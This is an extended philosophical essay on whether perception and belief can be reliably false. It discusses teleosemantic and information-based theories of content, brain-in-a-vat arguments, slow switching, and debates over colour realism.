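Alternatively, the feeling may correctly represent how hard the book presses on the hand, while the person falsely believes that it would press as hard anywhere. This would explain both the successes and the mistake about the moon just as well. Similarly, the villagers who believed in caloric could have been mistaken in what they perceived or in their theory of heat.

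Asking physicists could help separate the two explanations, since they have no false beliefs about lifting things on the moon. If the heaviness still seems to a physicist to belong to the book, that is some evidence that the feeling itself attributes an intrinsic property. But this evidence depends on her report of how the book seems, and a defender of an information-based theory may doubt that such reports reveal what a state represents.

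Artiga instead replies that because teleosemantics (the family of theories that explain content by function) allows some reliable misrepresentation, psychologists who accept it can still distinguish being reliable from being right. Mendelovici agrees, but points out that they could explain a mistake as reliable misrepresentation only if it were fairly recent. People have always lived under the Earth's gravity, so the theory rules out this explanation for heaviness, even though the explanation doesn't depend on how long people have been making the mistake.

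### Is it too easy to prove that tomatoes are red?

Mendelovici's other main reason for wanting to allow clean cases is metaphysical. Realism about a property, as she uses the term, is the view that some things have it. If a state can't be false in conditions of nonsemantic success, one can argue for realism about redness as follows:

1. People have experiences that represent redness.
2. Some of these experiences occur in conditions of nonsemantic success.
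3. If people represent a property in such conditions, then realism about that property is true.
4. Therefore, realism about redness is true.

People can apparently learn the first premise by introspection. The second follows from ordinary facts about how useful it is to see colours. The third comes from the theory of content. So anyone who accepts the theory can conclude that some things are red without examining the surface of a tomato, or even saying what a tomato would have to be like to count as red. Mendelovici thinks this makes realism much too easy to establish. To find out whether Bigfoot exists, people would look for oversized footprints and wouldn't expect a theory of the mind to settle the question.

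She compares the colour argument to a familiar argument against other theories of meaning. If a theory implies that nobody could think about water unless water existed, anyone could prove that water exists just by noticing that they were thinking about it. The colour argument also needs the second premise, about success, but she doesn't think this rescues the theory. Without that premise, the theory would still imply that either some things are red or experiences of red are defective in some way besides being false. Nobody should be able to learn that, either, from just a theory of content and an experience of a tomato.

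### Artiga's defence

Artiga accepts most of the first step. He agrees that teleosemantics rules out an error that has lasted long enough for selection to act on it, but he argues that the theory allows a great deal of systematic error short of that. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by large circles looks smaller than the one surrounded by small circles. The mechanism for seeing size evolved because it is usually right, but it makes the same error whenever someone looks at this figure.

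Mendelovici agrees that teleosemantics can explain the illusion but doubts that the illusion meets her definition. A state that represents the inner circle as two centimetres across, for example, is true of many other circles, so not all of its uses are false. The Penrose triangle, a drawing that seems to show a solid object with a shape nothing could have, is a better candidate. But it still differs from the colour case, because most of the shapes people see are really there. She suggests that the definition could exclude such illusions by requiring every member of a system of representations to be false.

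Artiga's other example is a toad that grows up in a laboratory and snaps at moving pellets all its life without meeting a fly. If the state behind the snapping represents flies, the toad is always wrong, and if flies became extinct, every toad would be. But Artiga describes the pellets as nutritious, so if the state means food, as Millikan holds for frogs, the toad is always right. His stronger point is that evolution may take centuries to change what a state represents, and until it does, a whole population could be making the same mistake.

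Artiga does not think it is a problem that teleosemantics rules out some errors. According to the theory, a state represents whatever explains the selection of the mechanism that produces it. To say that nothing could explain that selection without being what the state represents is, he writes, "just a different way of stating the theory". He adds that any theory that gives sufficient conditions for something rules out cases that meet the conditions without being that thing.

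This reply is right about the first step of the argument, which only works out what the theories imply, but it doesn't address the second. Suppose someone defined a fish as any animal that spends its whole life in the sea. They couldn't defend the definition against the example of whales by saying that counting whales as fish just restates it. Mendelovici likewise answers that a consequence may be unacceptable however directly it follows. Her objection therefore depends on whether she has good reasons for finding this one unacceptable.

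Mendelovici had also considered a more cautious defence, on which an information-based theory is true of the actual world and clean cases occur only in other possible worlds. The theory would then be false if colour, sweetness or morality turned out to be a clean case in the actual world. The right causal connections also wouldn't guarantee a content, because in some possible worlds a state would have those connections and represent something else. She asks in what sense it would then be a theory of representation.

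### The psychic's defence

Artiga also accepts that teleosemantics supports the argument for realism about colour, and he again denies that this is a problem. On his account, the claim that people represent redness in conditions of nonsemantic success means that redness explains why selection favoured the system that produces the experience. If so, there must have been some redness, at least in the past, which makes the third premise look obviously true.

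Mendelovici replies with an analogy to the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. The theory implies that if she imagines rain on Tuesday, it will rain on Tuesday, but imagining rain is not a reliable way to predict it. A defender might answer that, on this theory, "she imagines rain on Tuesday" is equivalent to "it will rain on Tuesday". The implication then becomes "if it will rain on Tuesday, it will rain on Tuesday", which is trivially true. But the rewritten sentence no longer mentions imagination, and the objection was to the supposed connection between imagination and the weather. Similarly, Artiga's version of the third premise is harmless only because it no longer mentions what anyone represents.

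The analogy shows that Artiga's rewording fails, but not that the third premise is false. A well-supported theory can make surprising inferences legitimate. Now that chemists know what water is, anyone can conclude that a glass of water contains hydrogen without testing it, and nobody objects that this is too easy. The psychic theory is absurd because nothing supports it, so the question is how much support the information-based theories have. Mendelovici reports David Bourget's suggestion that a theorist might not be entitled to the third premise until someone has independently established that things are coloured. She answers that philosophers would then have accepted these theories too soon, based on examples such as beavers, frogs and magnetic bacteria. That seems right, but it makes the argument more modest, since colour would be a test that the theories have yet to pass rather than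 one they have failed.

Artiga tries to defend the inference from content to existence by arguing that scientists make it too. Some researchers doubt that people have an innate fear of spiders, because only about 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. He takes them to assume that evolution could have given people such a fear only if there had been enough poisonous spiders to be afraid of. He thinks philosophers assume something similar when they argue that the concept of a carburettor can't be innate.

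Mendelovici takes both arguments to be about usefulness. The concept of a carburettor would have been useless to our ancestors even if carburettors had existed. A fear of spiders would have been of little use to them if hardly any spiders were dangerous, because the fear could help only if there were real dangers to avoid. But seeing colours could have been useful even if there were no colours, as the driver in the car park shows. So the spider example doesn't support a general rule that whatever people innately represent must once have existed.

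Artiga's last reply is that teleosemantics is compatible with there being no colours. If scientists discovered that colour experiences had never tracked anything, he would conclude that the experiences weren't representations, and that the mechanism behind them had spread by chance or as a by-product of something else. Mendelovici objects that nobody could then think "nothing is coloured" if it were true, because nobody would have a concept of colour. The reply also doesn't deal with her original example, in which colour experiences covary closely with something and this covariation is useful.

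### What does RED represent?

The argument about tomatoes is less decisive than it looks, because "redness" could mean two things. If it means whatever property RED has usefully covaried with, everyone can accept the first premise, but the conclusion is only that some surfaces reflect light in a certain way, which nobody denies. If it means a simple quality that surfaces seem to have over and above the way they reflect light, the conclusion would be a remarkable thing to learn from a theory of content. But a defender of the theory would say that RED does not represent any such quality and would reject the first premise.

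Mendelovici anticipates this. She grants that for any supposed clean case, a theorist can insist that the state represents what it covaries with. But she argues that there is other evidence about what a state represents, including introspection, behaviour, people's inferences and what is known about the nervous system. It would be optimistic to assume that this evidence will always favour the theory.

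Information-based theorists already use such evidence, and this seems to be her strongest point. When a theory implies that COW means "a cow or a horse on a dark night", its supporters assume that COW means cow and change the theory. If they were willing to accept whatever content a theory assigned, the disjunction problem would never have troubled them.

Still, we have much better evidence about what COW represents than about what RED represents. A woman who mistakes a horse for a cow will try to milk it, and will admit her mistake when she sees it in daylight. People who see a tomato as red infer that it isn't green, that it is visible, and that it looks more like an orange than a blueberry. We can't tell from these inferences whether RED represents a simple quality or a way of reflecting light. Heaviness is a more promising example, because people would expect different things on the moon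 depending on whether they felt heaviness as an intrinsic property or as a relation to the Earth. Even there, the evidence counts against information-based theories only if the mistake comes from the feeling and not from a separate belief.

The most important premise is therefore that independent evidence can show that a state represents something other than what it has usefully covaried with. If this is true, information-based theories are wrong to exclude clean cases, whether or not the argument for realism succeeds. Otherwise, the argument for realism reaches only a conclusion that is harmless to these theories.

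### Angles that always look too wide

In *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, Rubner (2023) looks for that evidence in the perception of ordinary spatial properties, which nobody thinks are unreal. In experiments by Nundy and colleagues (2000), people saw acute angles as slightly wider than they were (30° looked like about 33°) and obtuse angles as slightly narrower (150° looked like about 147°). In other experiments, ellipses whose height was 87% of their width looked circular.

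Rubner argues that the state that represents an angle as 33° normally occurs when the angle is 30°, and 33° angles normally produce a different state. Fodor's theory requires a law that 33° angles cause the state, and if this is right, there is no such law. It is also hard to see how the state could have acquired the function of carrying information about 33° angles. A change in the environment is unlikely to explain how it did, since the leading account of these errors is that human vision has adapted to long-standing regularities in the natural environment.

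Rubner thinks that information-based theories can survive if they let a state represent a value close to the one it covaries with. For a margin of error m, a represented value v₁ and a covarying value v₂, he requires that

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ m.

For angles, he sets m at 3°, the largest error in the experiments. The state for 33° then passes, because 33 − 30 = 3. In reply to the objection that a single margin is too crude, he suggests a curve that gives the size of the error for each angle.

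The margin allows the state to be false, but it doesn't explain why the state represents 33°. Angles of 31° and 32° are also within 3° of 30°, and so is 30° itself, which would make the state true. The curve doesn't explain it either, since the experimenters could draw it only by working out what people's states represented. Rubner therefore adds the condition that there must be an explanation of why the state doesn't match the angle. The explanation he favours is that a flat image on the retina could come from many different arrangements in space, and vision settles on the most likely source. If content depends on the most likely source, the theory has a basis for assigning 33°. But then the state should be right fairly often in the scenes that made that source the most likely. The error would be more like the thermometer's in the afternoon sun than the slipped plate's, although Rubner thinks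 it plausible that such illusions persist in realistic settings.

The way the experimenters detected the error also keeps this from being a clean case. In one test, people turned a separate line until it seemed to continue one arm of the angle. They set it slightly off, so they judged two lines to be aligned when they weren't. A theorist could say that the state supposedly representing 33° really represents 30°, but that wouldn't make the judgement about alignment true. People judge alignment correctly in many other situations, and those judgements help to fix what "aligned" means for them. An information-based theory can therefore allow the mistake, as it can with the bees whose dances for one direction are always false. But if nothing were coloured, there would be no accurate judgements of colour to help fix what colour experiences represent.

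## Could a thinker be wrong about nearly everything?

The people who misjudged angles were right about most other things, and what they got right helped determine what their mistakes meant. A thinker who was wrong about nearly everything would have very few correct judgments to play that role. Several philosophers have argued that no such thinker is possible, and they count it in favor of a theory of content if it has this consequence. Mendelovici, by contrast, thinks it is embarrassing for a theory to let us prove that tomatoes are red. Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam drew much larger conclusions about the world from their views of content, and welcomed them. *Perspectival Externalism Is the Antidote for Radical Skepticism* defends the same general strategy, on which the best theory of thought and experience entails that the world is much as we take it to be.

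### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson approached content by asking how someone could work out what strangers mean without a dictionary. Suppose a visitor to a remote fishing village hears people say "tamo" whenever a heron lands. She will guess that "tamo" means heron. To get started, she has to assume that the villagers are mostly right about what is in front of them, which Davidson called the principle of charity. Otherwise she could guess that "tamo" means teapot and that the villagers keep mistaking herons for teapots, and she could make any word mean anything by supposing enough mistakes. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that an interpreter must often take people's beliefs to be about whatever she thinks causes them, and concluded that the most basic beliefs really are about their causes.

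Davidson also argued that a false belief needs true ones around it. A villager who mistakes a plastic bag for a heron can be wrong about herons only because he has true beliefs about them, such as that they are birds with long legs that stand in shallow water. The more of these beliefs we imagine him without, the less clear it is that he is thinking about herons at all. Davidson concluded that any one belief may be false, but most must be true, so belief is "in its nature veridical". He thought this an advantage over the theories of W. V. Quine and Michael Dummett, which traced meaning to sensory experience and so, in his view, allowed that most of people's beliefs could be false.

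One objection is that charity produces agreement, which isn't the same as truth. A visitor who believed in caloric would judge the villagers right about kettles because they believe in it too, even though caloric doesn't exist. Davidson answered by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes people to say what they say. This interpreter uses the same method as any other, and so finds the villagers mostly right by its own standards. Since everything it believes is true, the villagers must be mostly right.

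Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that this tells us about the villagers only if an omniscient interpreter actually exists. Anthony Brueckner replied that Davidson needs only a possible interpreter who knows all about our world. A more serious problem is explaining why such an interpreter would be charitable. The visitor needs charity because she doesn't know what the villagers think. Someone who knew everything would already know what they think, and would also know if they were wrong about nearly everything.

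Davidson can reply that there is nothing further to know, because what people believe just is what a fully informed interpreter would take them to believe. That may be right, but then the interpreter's omniscience adds little to the argument. The important premise is that basic beliefs are about their usual causes, and an information-based theorist already accepts something close to this without appealing to an interpreter.

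### Putnam's brain in a vat

Putnam tested a similar premise on a modern version of Descartes's demon. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagines a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat of nutrients. A computer stimulates its nerves just as a body in an ordinary world would. The machinery came into existence by chance, so there are no programmers who know about trees and could pass on their concepts.

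The brain seems to be wrong about nearly everything, since it thinks that it has hands and walks among trees. Putnam argued that it has no such thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can refer to a kind of thing without some causal contact with it, or with things in terms of which they could describe it.
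2. The brain has had no such contact with trees, so its "tree" thoughts are not about trees.
3. For the same reason, its "brain" and "vat" thoughts are not about brains and vats.
4. If its thought "I am a brain in a vat" means anything, it means something like "I am a brain in a vat in the image", where the image is the world that the computer presents.
5. In the image, it has an ordinary body and is not in a vat. So its thought is false.

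Someone who has never been in a vat would also be wrong to think "I am a brain in a vat". Putnam concluded that the supposition refutes itself, because nobody who thinks it can be right. The contact he requires may be indirect, as when people refer to dinosaurs through fossils or, on some views, when a language model learns about trees only from text.

Getting from "my sentence 'I am a brain in a vat' is false" to "I am not a brain in a vat" takes a further step. I have to know that my word "brain" refers to brains, and critics object that I can't know this if I may be speaking the language of a brain in a vat. David Christensen answers that the step is valid in either language, and that I can know I am speaking my own language without knowing which of the two it is. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, also rejects the common complaint that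 a causal theory would prevent us from knowing what our own words mean.

More importantly for misrepresentation, Putnam's premise gives only a necessary condition for reference. It shows that the brain isn't wrong about trees, but not that it is right about anything else. He suggests that "tree" might refer to trees in the image, to the electrical impulses that cause experiences of trees, or to the features of the program that produce those impulses. Each of these referents would make different beliefs true. For example, an impulse isn't taller than a person, so if "tree" referred to impulses, the brain's belief that most trees are taller than people would be true only with a good deal of reinterpretation.

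Thomas Nagel thought that the argument just replaces one worry with another. If a brain in a vat can't think the truth about its situation, perhaps we can't think the truth about ours. One reply is that learning a new language gives us new concepts without making us doubt all our old ones, because its speakers live in the same world as we do. But Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright argue that we can describe Nagel's predicament in very general terms, as one in which we cannot represent facts of enormous importance to us. This seems right, though the predicament is a kind of ignorance, and the brain could be badly off in this way without having false beliefs.

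### Chalmers on worlds made of computation

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues for the stronger claim that the brain's beliefs are mostly true. He doesn't start from a theory of reference. He thinks the causal theory is too loose to support this conclusion, because it doesn't specify which causal connections are enough. Chemists who used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off had plenty of causal contact with fires, but the word referred to nothing. The brain's word "tree" might fail to refer in the same way.

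He begins instead with three hypotheses about our own world:

- Physical processes consist, at a deeper level, of computations.
- Beings outside space and time created physical reality.
- Our minds are outside physical space but interact with it.

None of these would show that there are no tables. If we discovered that electrons consisted of bits, we would conclude that tables did too, just as quantum mechanics changed what physicists thought tables were made of. Chalmers then argues that if we accept all three, and add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, we have described someone who has always been in a simulation. So that person should also conclude that tables exist and are made of bits.

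One might object that the brain thinks it is out in the sun when it is in a dark laboratory. Chalmers answers that if Descartes was right and minds are not in space, the sun never shines on anybody's mind, but people can still be out in the sun, because that depends on what their minds are connected to. The brain's word "Tucson" refers to a simulated place, and the brain may really be there. Chalmers doubts that "friend" changes its reference so easily, but he thinks the brain can have friends in our sense of the word if the other people in the simulation are conscious.

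Chalmers's argument assumes a simulation with an element for every particle, in which the elements affect one another as the particles would. If the computer simulates only one neighbourhood and generates the rest when necessary, the brain's beliefs about nearby things are true but many of its beliefs about distant places are false. If there is no computer, and the experiences are random but orderly by an immense coincidence, he thinks there is no external world for the beliefs to be true of. He calls this the Chaos Hypothesis, and it is the only clear case he finds of error about the whole external world. On a strict causal theory, even this would not be massive error, because states with no causes would have no content and so could not be false.

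Chalmers still holds this view. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, he writes that if we are in a perfect simulation, most of our beliefs are true. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he replies to Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both deny that simulated objects would be real.

### A brain that went into the vat yesterday

These arguments concern a brain that has been in a vat all its life. Suppose instead that surgeons remove a forester's brain while she sleeps and connect it to a computer. In the morning, she thinks she sees an oak outside her window. Her thought is about oaks, because she has spent thirty years among them, but it is false. Chalmers agrees about such cases. He imagines that he was connected yesterday to a simulation in which he flew to Las Vegas. If he now thinks he is in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas still refers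 to the real city.

A person who has just entered a vat still has many true older beliefs, such as that she was born in Sydney and that there is water in the oceans. She is therefore wrong about nearly everything around her, but not about nearly everything. Her errors will multiply as she forms beliefs about the day's news, the weather and the state of her woods. How long such beliefs remain false depends on the theory of content.

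On a statistical theory that counts every past occasion equally, the forester would be wrong until computer states had caused as many of her "tree" thoughts as trees had. If she has these thoughts at a steady rate, that takes another thirty years. If only the latest 100 days count, it takes 50 days, as it did for the weather signals with crossed wires.

On Dretske's early theory, the lessons in which she learned about trees permanently settled the content of her concept of a tree, so she will be wrong about trees for life. But she can also learn new concepts in the vat. If she meets a man there called Harold, "Harold" refers to something in the computer. Her thought that Harold is standing under an oak is then about a simulated man and a real kind of tree. The thought is false, although she is right that Harold exists.

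On Fodor's theory, what her thoughts mean depends only on her present dispositions. If the surgeons returned her brain to a body, trees would again produce TREE, the state she is in when she thinks she sees one. So if TREE meant tree before the operation, it presumably still does. But a brain that had always been in a vat could have the same dispositions. Unless Fodor also requires that trees have actually caused some uses of TREE, that brain could think about trees too, and it would be wrong every time it thought it saw one. Putnam tried to rule out this kind of lifelong error.

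According to theories based on natural selection, the visual system acquired its functions from what it did for the forester's ancestors, and no operation on her can change that. Her states for edges and shapes will therefore be false whenever the computer produces them. The same holds for a brain that scientists grow in a vat from a human embryo, since it has the same ancestors. But a brain that came into existence by chance, as the machinery in Putnam's story did, would be like Davidson's Swampman. Its states would have no content, so they could not be false.

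| Theory | A brain that has always been in a vat | The forester's perceptual beliefs in the vat |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical dependence | Mostly right, about the computer | Wrong until causes in the vat predominate |
| Dretske's learning period | Mostly right, about the computer | Wrong for life where they use old concepts |
| Ideal conditions | Wrong for life, unless the vat counts as ideal | Wrong for life, with the same exception |
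| Fodor, present dispositions only | Wrong for life | Wrong for life |
| Fodor, with the requirement of actual causes | Not about trees | Wrong for life |
| Selection among ancestors | Innate sensory states wrong for life, or empty if it has no ancestors | Innate sensory states wrong for life; learned ones may change |

So not all information-based theories exclude massive error. The statistical theories exclude it for a brain that has always been in a vat and imply that it would be temporary for the forester. The others permit it in at least some cases, usually because they fix content by conditions that the brain is no longer in or has never been in.

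### Does content move when the world does?

The idea that the forester's errors eventually stop being errors may seem too convenient. She hasn't learned anything or decided to use her words differently. If someone showed her the laboratory after forty years, she would probably say "so those weren't trees", and not that "tree" had changed its meaning.

Philosophers have discussed a similar change in detail, using Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H2O. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes Oscar, who is moved there from Earth without knowing it. At first his word "water" still denotes H2O, so he is wrong when he points at a river and says "water". Externalists (philosophers who hold that content depends partly on a person's surroundings) often say that the word eventually comes to denote XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia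 of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* notes that many current theories of content more or less entail externalism, so information-based theorists can't easily ignore this case.

In their defence, words do sometimes change their reference without anyone intending it. In an example from Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a mistake that later speakers passed on, though they all meant to use the name as others did. What the forester would say in the laboratory is also weaker evidence than it seems, because seeing real trees again might revive her old concept.

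Her memories are a harder problem. Suppose "tree" has come to refer to something in the computer, and she remembers that she climbed a tree when she was seven. If the memory now has the new content, it is false, because she climbed nothing in any computer. The change would have corrected her beliefs about the present but made her beliefs about the past false. Chalmers imagines a similar case, in which a person was recently created, complete with memories, inside a new simulation. That person's beliefs about the present are mostly true, and those about her past are false.

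One way to avoid this is to say that the forester gains a new concept and keeps the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, Tyler Burge, Paul Boghossian and John Gibbons favour this kind of view, although the usual assumption is that the new concept replaces the old. Her memory can then stay true. But she can't tell the two concepts apart, so when she reasons from "I climbed a tree" and "that is a tree" to "I once climbed something of that kind", she may be using "tree" in two senses without noticing.

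De Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, instead accepts that the environment at the time of remembering fixes what a memory is about. This would keep the forester's reasoning consistent but apparently make her memory of the climb false. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, objects that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory. The choice between these views seems partly empirical, since it depends on whether the brain keeps old information separate or reconstructs it with its present concepts, but on any of them the forester will be wrong about something for a long time.

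Putnam's argument doesn't rule out that surgeons moved one of us to a vat last night. Thomas Tymoczko and Putnam thought we can dismiss this possibility because we know medicine isn't advanced enough. Christensen thinks it is as troubling as the original one, presumably because what we know about medicine comes from the same senses the vat would deceive.

### Why colour remains open

Even if Davidson was right that most of a person's beliefs must be true, all her beliefs about colour could be false, because they are a small share of the total. His premise that each basic belief is about its usual cause is more relevant to colour than this conclusion. If the premise is correct, the belief that a tomato is red is about the way its skin reflects light, and it is true. But Mendelovici disputes this premise, so Davidson's argument can't be used to answer her.

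The forester example doesn't support Mendelovici's argument either. The forester's thoughts about oaks can be false because she had true ones earlier, or because her ancestors' eyes once responded to real edges, but in a world without colours, the concept RED would have no such history of accuracy.

A person's senses and beliefs might also differ in accuracy. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers discusses a view on which colour experience attributes to objects a simple quality that nothing has, while the judgement "that tomato is red" is true because it requires only an ordinary physical property. He suggests treating space in the same way, so that someone in a simulation could have false spatial experiences but true spatial beliefs. Horgan accepts this division between experience and belief for ordinary perception but denies that anything in a simulation could count as space. Chalmers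 replies that this restriction seems to come from theory rather than from how space looks. If the division is sound, an argument that most beliefs are true does not settle whether every colour experience is false.

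## Do human senses systematically misrepresent the world?

Whether anyone's colour experiences are false depends partly on facts about eyes and brains, many of which scientists have measured. A typical experiment finds that people's reports of some physical quantity, such as the steepness of a hill, don't match its actual value. This mismatch alone doesn't show that a sense has misrepresented anything, because the sense might represent a different quantity correctly or represent nothing at all. People might also see the hill correctly but choose the wrong number to describe it.

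### Different surfaces that look the same

The best-known realist theory identifies an object's colour with a type of reflectance. Reflectance is the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, who defended the theory in 2003, compared colour vision to a household thermostat in a passage that Gatzia quotes in *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision*. Someone has to set the dial correctly before the thermostat can detect that a room is below 65 °F, but the room's temperature doesn't depend on the dial. Similarly, people need a certain kind of eye to detect redness, but on this view a tomato would be red even if nobody had such an eye.

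The eye measures reflectance coarsely. In daylight it relies on three types of receptor, called cones, and the response of each type i is roughly

response = Σ E(λ) R(λ) Sᵢ(λ),

where the sum runs over the visible wavelengths λ, E is the light that falls on the surface, R is the surface's reflectance and Sᵢ is the cone's sensitivity. The eye thus reduces a whole curve to three numbers, and many different curves yield the same three. Surfaces that look the same in a given light although their reflectances differ are called metamers.

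Dupre, in *Correspondence and Construction*, argues that metamers are a problem for anyone who thinks colour vision tracks something in the environment. Either all but one of the surfaces in each set of metamers look the wrong colour, or the colour people see them as sharing seems not to be a feature of the surfaces themselves. But a realist can define grey, for example, as a large set of reflectances that includes all the metamers. Two grey cards that match in daylight then both look the colour they are. The experience is merely unspecific, like the mark on the saturated thermometer that meant "30 or above". The set is odd, and no physicist would pick it out without knowing about human eyes, but a thermostat that came on at 3, 17 and 41 °C would also group temperatures oddly without misrepresenting any of them.

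The same two cards may look different from each other under a lamp. If both are grey, at least one then looks the wrong colour. This error depends on unusual light, and information-based theories can explain it the same way they explain the horse on the dark night.

### Why blue looks more like purple than like green

Some shades of red look neither yellowish nor bluish, whereas every shade of orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Red, green, yellow and blue all have such unmixed shades, which psychologists call unique hues. The usual explanation is that later stages of the visual system compare red with green and blue with yellow. Reflectances alone give no reason to expect these four hues to be special.

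Pautz's *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?* presents a related mismatch as an argument against realism. In its example, Maxwell looks at a purple grape, a blue ball and a green leaf, and says that blue resembles purple more than it resembles green. Almost everyone would agree. But the typical reflectance curve of a blue object is, if anything, more like a green object's than a purple one's. So if colours are reflectances, Maxwell's claim appears to be false.

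Byrne and Hilbert reply that there are four basic properties (being reddish, greenish, yellowish and bluish), each of which is a set of reflectances. All blue and purple things are bluish, but green things needn't be, which makes Maxwell's statement true. Pautz objects that this won't work for smell. Citral and limonene both smell of citrus, while carvone smells of mint, yet limonene's chemical structure is, if anything, closer to carvone's than to citral's. Nobody has found a short list of basic smells that could serve the same role as the four hues.

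The mismatch doesn't show that Maxwell sees the grape, the ball or the leaf as having the wrong colour. Similarly, the marks on a water thermometer are unevenly related to temperature, but each could still stand for the temperature at which the column reaches it. Any error is in how the colours seem to be related. A realist who rejects Byrne and Hilbert's reply and thinks "resembles" refers to ordinary physical similarity has to accept that people are systematically wrong about which colours are alike.

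Pautz's other argument starts from the finding that colours that look alike produce similar patterns of activity in V4, a brain area involved in colour vision. Pautz imagines Twin Maxwell, who belongs to a species that evolved slightly different wiring. His V4 responds to the grape and the leaf exactly as Maxwell's does, but its response to the ball is closer to its response to the leaf than to the grape. So he sorts the ball with the leaf, while Maxwell sorts it with the grape. The same type of reflectance causes both men's responses to the ball. Pautz thinks the ball most likely looks blue to Maxwell and greenish to his twin. He concludes that what they experience depends on more than the reflectance their states track.

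This is a serious problem for philosophers such as Michael Tye, who hold that what an experience is like consists in what it represents. It is less serious for someone who offers only a theory of content, because they can say that both men's states represent the same reflectance but feel different. Nothing in the example indicates that either man is wrong about the ball.

Pautz argues by elimination that colour experience is false. If colours aren't reflectances, they might be dispositions of objects to produce certain brain states. But a ball's disposition to produce a brain state doesn't cause that state, so the visual system can't track the disposition. Colours also don't look like relations to brains. Colin McGinn proposes that colours are simple properties that objects acquire because they look coloured to normal perceivers. This requires a special law connecting how things look with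 how they are, and Pautz sees no reason to believe in one. The remaining view is that nothing is coloured and that the brain projects colours onto objects because doing so is useful.

The conclusion depends on every step of the argument and on the assumption that experience attributes a simple quality to objects. Someone who thinks that a reflectance can look simple, much as water doesn't look like H₂O, will reject that assumption. The measurements of reflectances and of V4 help to explain why colours look related as they do, but they don't show that colour experience is mistaken.

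### When two people disagree about green

Two people who pass the standard tests for colour vision can still see the same chip differently. It can look purely green to one and slightly bluish to the other. Cohen, in *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, argues that nothing could make one of them right and the other wrong. He reports that Byrne and Hilbert think there is a fact about who is right, even if nobody can ever know it, and he calls this view "pretty desperate". A realist can also reply, as Pautz takes seriously, that both people are right because the chip has two overlapping colours and each person detects one.

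Cohen's own view, relationalism, is that a colour is a relation between an object, a perceiver and the conditions of viewing. The chip is purely green for one person in those conditions but not for the other, so they don't disagree. Relationalism still allows mistakes about colour, and Cohen describes one of his own. He had rented a red Chevrolet, and at night he walked past it repeatedly because it looked grey under the car park's sodium lamps. It was grey for him in that light, so to that extent he saw it correctly. But he also wrongly took it to be simply grey. For Cohen, that means roughly grey for people like him in conditions like those they usually encounter.

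Relationalism allows color perception to be wrong in a few people or on a few occasions, but a whole population can't normally be wrong, because whatever looks red to nearly everyone in everyday conditions is red. Relationalism therefore permits about as much error as the ideal-conditions theory of content, and for much the same reason.

Brown, in *Colour variation without objective colour*, accepts the same facts about variation and agrees that no perceiver has a better claim than another to see an object's true colour, but he infers that objects have no colours and that every colour experience is false. He objects that relationalists count an experience as accurate merely because an object caused it, which makes accuracy too easy to achieve.

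The same observations have thus led to estimates of error ranging from almost none to all, and further studies of variation are unlikely to decide between them. Brown and Cohen disagree about what colour experience attributes to a chip, and we would need a different kind of evidence to settle that. Brown points out that colours seem to belong to surfaces and to move with objects. This favours his view a little, but an object's reflectance also moves with it.

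### Is colour vision for detecting colours?

Gatzia argues that colour experience is a reliable misrepresentation, whereas Mendelovici claimed only that it might turn out to be one. Byrne and Hilbert had said that there would be no obvious reason for selection to have produced a system that recovers reflectances accurately unless detecting reflectance was one of colour vision's functions. Gatzia replies that selection favoured making things visible, which requires contrast rather than accuracy.

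Much of her evidence comes from the philosopher Kathleen Akins's work on how rods and cones cooperate. Rods, the receptors that work in dim light, are selective about wavelength just as cones are, although people usually associate them with black-and-white vision. They respond best at about 498 nanometres, while the three types of cone respond best at about 420, 534 and 564. As evening falls and the rods take over, a red object that looked brighter than a blue one at noon starts to look dimmer than it. The visual system can also create a contrast between two surfaces that reflect the same total amount of light, because its receptors are more sensitive to some wavelengths than to others.

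Gatzia adds an explanation from the neuroscientist Dale Purves and his colleagues. The light that reaches the eye mixes the effects of the surface and the illumination, and they argue that the brain has no independent access to either. Over many generations of trial and error, visual systems came to rank patterns of light by how often they had occurred, and kept the rankings that led to successful behaviour. A strawberry looks red every time because the ranking is stable, not because the visual system has computed its reflectance.

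This may be a good account of how colour vision works, but it doesn't establish that colour vision misrepresents. If the function of colour vision was never to detect colour, a defender of teleosemantics can reply, much as Artiga did, that its states don't represent colours at all. Gatzia needs a separate reason to think that experiences attribute colours to strawberries. And if strawberries look red in nearly all conditions, the experience covaries with some feature of strawberries, whatever process in the brain produces it, so an information-based theorist can say that the experience represents that feature.

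The change at dusk is better evidence of error. If brightness represents how much light a surface reflects, the rankings at noon and at dusk can't both be correct. But this shows at most an error in some conditions, like the thermometer's error in the afternoon sun.

An experiment on colours that no surface has gives a clearer example. Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida showed people a red area beside a green one and used an eye-tracker to keep the border between them fixed on the retina. An image that stays still on the retina soon fades, and the brain fills the gap with what surrounds it, here red on one side and green on the other. Some people saw tiny red and green dots, some saw islands of one colour in the other, and some saw a colour they had never seen before. One of this last group, an artist, couldn't name the colour, while others described it as reddish green.

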